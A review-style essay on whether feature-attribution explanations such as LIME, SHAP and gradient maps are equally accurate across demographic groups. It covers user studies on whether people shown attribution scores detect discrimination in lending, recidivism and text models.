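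To rule out biased training data, they trained two models from scratch on the perfectly balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of the runs still showed a difference, so they concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models were trained to identify the gender in a sentence. A model could learn to look for "she" and answer "male" whenever the word is missing, and accurate explanations of the two answers would then differ. A comparison of methods on one model supports their conclusion better. Explanations from LIME and SHAP almost always differed in complexity between the male and female sentences, while those from the gradient methods rarely did. Because the model and the sentences were the same, the choice of method must have affected the result.

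Some recent evidence points the other way. In the eye-screening models of *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, maps were about equally similar within each demographic group (average similarity was between 0.53 and 0.57 for one method), and the group with the most accurate predictions didn't have the most consistent maps. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied language models that turn attribution scores into prose. Factual errors in the prose were triggered by certain feature values that were more common in some groups, but not by group membership itself. However, the text's tone and the features it mentioned did depend on the protected attribute.

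### When the explanation is the test for bias

Unequal errors matter most when an auditor uses the explanations to look for discrimination, because the errors can then create or hide the very difference the auditor wants to measure. Balagopalan and colleagues proved an exact relation for explanations that imitate a model's predictions:

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error for men − average error for women.

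Both gaps are demographic parity gaps. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and the imitation approves 48% and 40%. The imitation's average errors are −2 points for men and +10 points for women, so it shows a gap of 8 points instead of 20. If it had overstated both approval rates by 10 points, its gap would have been correct.

The direction of the errors therefore matters, and it makes the measured gaps less alarming. For the Adult network, LIME's agreement with the model differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. Most of the errors must have cancelled within each group. An auditor who used LIME's predictions to estimate the gap between men and women in the model's predictions would have been nearly right, even though LIME was wrong about many individuals, most of them men.

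Averages of absolute scores have no such protection. Suppose a model ignores sex, but sampling error makes the scores for sex vary around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 point for men and 3 points for women. The average absolute score is 0.8 points for men and 2.4 for women, so sex appears to matter three times as much for women. The signed averages are close to 0 for both groups. An auditor can catch this by rerunning the method and comparing each group's average score with its average variation between runs.

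Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model reasons in the same way about every group. They describe two applicants who are identical except for their group and who both get loans, although the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. A difference between their attribution scores may reflect how the model treats them, but the same difference in another case may be noise. Dai and colleagues note that a model can also be built to discriminate while its attributions look harmless. Varying the applicant's group and debt and recording the model's outputs would show directly whether it treats debt differently for each group.

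## Whether people shown attributions recognise discrimination

An attribution audit usually ends with a person reading the scores, and even exact scores are useful only if that person draws the right conclusion from them. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested readers with scores that were correct by construction. The model was a logistic regression, and each score was either a feature's weight or that weight times the applicant's value for the feature, so any mistake came from how people read the scores.

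### Gender on the list

The 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from real records, but the researchers invented the applicants' genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. The model learned this pattern. Each participant saw the model's predictions while judging ten applicants, and the model always favoured three of the five men and two of the five women.

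Some participants also saw a bar chart of attribution scores. The profiles shown to 119 people listed gender, and those shown to the other 231 listed a university, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The table gives the effect of adding the chart, with an asterisk for statistically significant effects.

| Effect of showing the scores | Gender listed | University listed |
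|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness across genders (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women predicted to repay | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men predicted to repay | −4 points | 0 |
| Women's rate divided by men's rate | −0.13* | −0.10* |

When the chart included gender, many more people recognised that the model was unfair, yet their own decisions became less favourable to women. The rate of favourable decisions for women fell by 13 points. Each participant judged five women, so this is about two fewer favourable decisions for every three participants. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's alone. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the scores helped people to rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

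The study may exaggerate this effect because the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model. A participant who answered "neutral" because they saw that gender had counted against a woman was recorded as accepting the model's prediction that she would pay late. Written comments suggest that some participants did answer "neutral" for this reason.

The scores also made participants about four percentage points more accurate, but this does not justify the model. The researchers measured accuracy against data in which they had made women worse borrowers, so participants who corrected for the bias tended to lose accuracy.

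### When only a proxy is listed

When the chart listed the university in place of gender, nothing in it indicated that the model's decisions were still less favourable to women. The small rise in the fairness rating could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that leaving gender off the list made people think the model was fairer. People didn't notice the discrimination, but they did feel they understood the model better, rating it 0.69 points more predictable on a five-point scale. That rating didn't rise when gender was listed.

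Participants' comments show how this happened. Without the chart, people relied on their own opinions of a college or said they had never heard of it. With the chart, they repeated the model's preferences. One explained a prediction against an applicant from a women's college by writing, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." People who already trusted AI were especially likely to call this model fair. When gender was among the listed features, prior trust made no significant difference to the fairness rating.

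Most real proxies would be harder to spot than university, the only strong proxy among the facts that participants saw. A reader may know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college, but a variable such as the average default rate of a college's former students gives far fewer clues. Even with university as the proxy, one participant who thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

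### Supplying the missing facts

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had favoured women at only about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold that American guidelines use as a warning sign. Some people in the university group also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

Among people in the university group who had the chart, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised the share of women predicted to repay by ten percentage points. The ratio of that share to the share for men rose by 0.16. People without the chart also rated the model as less fair once they had both facts, but their decisions didn't become significantly more equal. The scores therefore helped people who already knew what to look for, because the chart showed how much a women's college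 had counted against each applicant.

The benefit mostly just offset the earlier harm, though. People who had the chart and both facts made decisions about as equal as those of people who had neither the chart nor the facts. Some readers were unmoved, including one who wrote, "If the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

Every participant received at least the first fact, so some of the change could be due to practice, or to a survey question about gender that came before the second round. These probably had little effect by themselves, because people without the chart hardly changed when they learned only that the model was biased. An attribution list contains neither of the facts that helped, so an auditor has to get the approval rates from the model's decisions and the link between college and gender from the data.

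### Noticing gender without detecting bias

Every model in the lending experiment was biased, so a participant who objected whenever gender appeared on a chart would have seemed to recognise discrimination. The same participant would have objected just as strongly to a model in which gender changed no decisions. A better test has to include some predictions that participants should trust.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who used an AI to predict occupations from short biographies. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from De-Arteaga's university, reports that participants suspected gender bias and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender instead of words relevant to the job. These overrides were no more accurate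 than the others. Goyal and colleagues note that people overrode the AI even where doing so made the combined decisions less fair. For example, if the AI correctly identifies a woman as a surgeon but the explanation highlights "she", a reader who suspects bias and overrides the prediction introduces an error that disadvantages her.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of six predictions each, from 1 to 7. Two of the six would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation. One listed the model's weights as rows of plus and minus signs. Another gave the changes that would have reversed the prediction, for example that a defendant named Nolan would have been judged unlikely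 to reoffend if he had been Caucasian. The other two described how often similar people in the data had reoffended.

The statements about reversals separated the race-dependent predictions from the rest significantly better than the list of weights did. This is unsurprising, because each statement gives the result of a flip test, while the list of weights was the same for every defendant. Individual attribution scores would have had the same problem. When SHAP is used to explain the log-odds of a logistic regression, it gives every defendant of the same race the same score for race, so the scores can't identify the 23 people whose predictions depended on race.

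Some participants did not object when they read that race had decided the outcome. A third considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and they did not rate the more biased model as less fair. The advantage of reversal statements in exposing that model's bias was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for these attitudes, and each combination of model and explanation had only about 20 participants. Still, the result is a good reason not to test for discrimination by asking readers whether a model is fair, since a lender cannot legally use race just because its staff consider it reasonable.

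The same experiment contains an example of false reassurance. Half the participants judged a second model, which Dodge and colleagues had trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. Its weight on race was close to zero, and one participant who read the list of weights wrote that "it is fair because it doesn't discriminate by race". The participant could have written the same about a model whose developer had only deleted race from the data and left its proxies in.

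### Faults that nobody has mentioned

A reader who hasn't been told about a proxy is in much the same position as the participants in a study by Adebayo and colleagues, who followed their automatic tests of planted image faults with an experiment on 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They looked at classifiers of dog breeds and said how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps and others only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible faults in the images and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

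| What participants had | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| No warning, SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 |
| Warning, predictions only | 3 | 4 |
| Warning, SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. That is right, since 3 is the middle of the scale. But the maps were of some use, since people who saw only predictions recommended the faulty model as readily as the sound one, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps were more hesitant. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant without a warning but not with one, which is odd if knowing about the fault helps people read the maps. Warned participants who saw only predictions even preferred the faulty model, so some of these medians probably reflect chance.

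Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning, when the median rating was 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user chooses beforehand, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A lending auditor could similarly name a suspected proxy and test for it directly, instead of relying on noticing it in a list of scores.

### Scores with and without signs

A small 2025 experiment suggests that how the scores are displayed may also matter. Wang and colleagues gave six annotators 48 comments that mentioned race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. For each comment, annotators saw either three explanations with signed scores or three with unsigned scores, and rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and the effect of swapping the racial group, along with how easy they found each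 explanation to interpret.

| Scores shown | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention, unsigned | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP, signed | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned (L2 norm) | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, signed (mean) | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Four of the six annotators said that the unsigned scores helped them more, because they were less noisy and made the task easier. The two occlusion rows give the cleanest comparison, because their scores are identical except for the signs. The correlation was 0.09 higher for the unsigned version, but with 48 comments a correlation of about 0.4 has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance. When Wang and colleagues counted only explanations that annotators had found reasonably easy to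 interpret, the signed version did better, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.29.

As in the automatic tests, the measure of unfairness ignored direction, which favoured unsigned scores. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so some of the correlation may come from annotators' own sense of which comments a model would mishandle.

The L2 norm of gradient times input did fairly well in the automatic test. People found it the easiest explanation to interpret, but it was among the least helpful to them. One possible reason is that a reader compares "Black" with the other words in the same comment, while the automatic test compared the word's score with the scores of identity words in other comments.

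### Trust and reliance

The main worry about showing people attributions is that a plausible list of reasons will make them trust a model they shouldn't. Research outside discrimination partly supports this. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and finds that explanations based on feature importance rarely help people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw such explanations did worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who worked without AI. Explanations that showed similar examples didn't have this effect. Dodge and colleagues found that people who already trusted machine learning became even more confident in a prediction's fairness when they saw the model's weights.

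In the lending experiment, however, participants who saw a score for gender thought less of the model but followed it more, so "trust" isn't quite the right word for their response. Goyal and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on bids for rental housing, by Xinru Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after the predictions and explanations were removed. A warning that a model is biased may therefore do little to help a loan officer who has to decide case after case with its scores on the screen.

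Auditors judge the model rather than the applicants. The result for gender is encouraging for them, because the scores made people much more likely to recognise direct discrimination. The result for the proxy is discouraging for both auditors and loan officers. Professional auditors might do better than the online workers in these studies, who had no training in lending or criminal justice and spent only minutes on each model. But many of the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study had experience with machine learning, and they still didn't reject the faulty models.

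Some of the errors in the lending experiment were failures to do simple arithmetic. One participant, who already knew that the model was biased, agreed that a woman would pay late because she seemed "to have more negatives than positives". Without the bar for gender, her positives would have outweighed her negatives. Showing the participant the model's prediction for a man with the same application would have made that calculation unnecessary.
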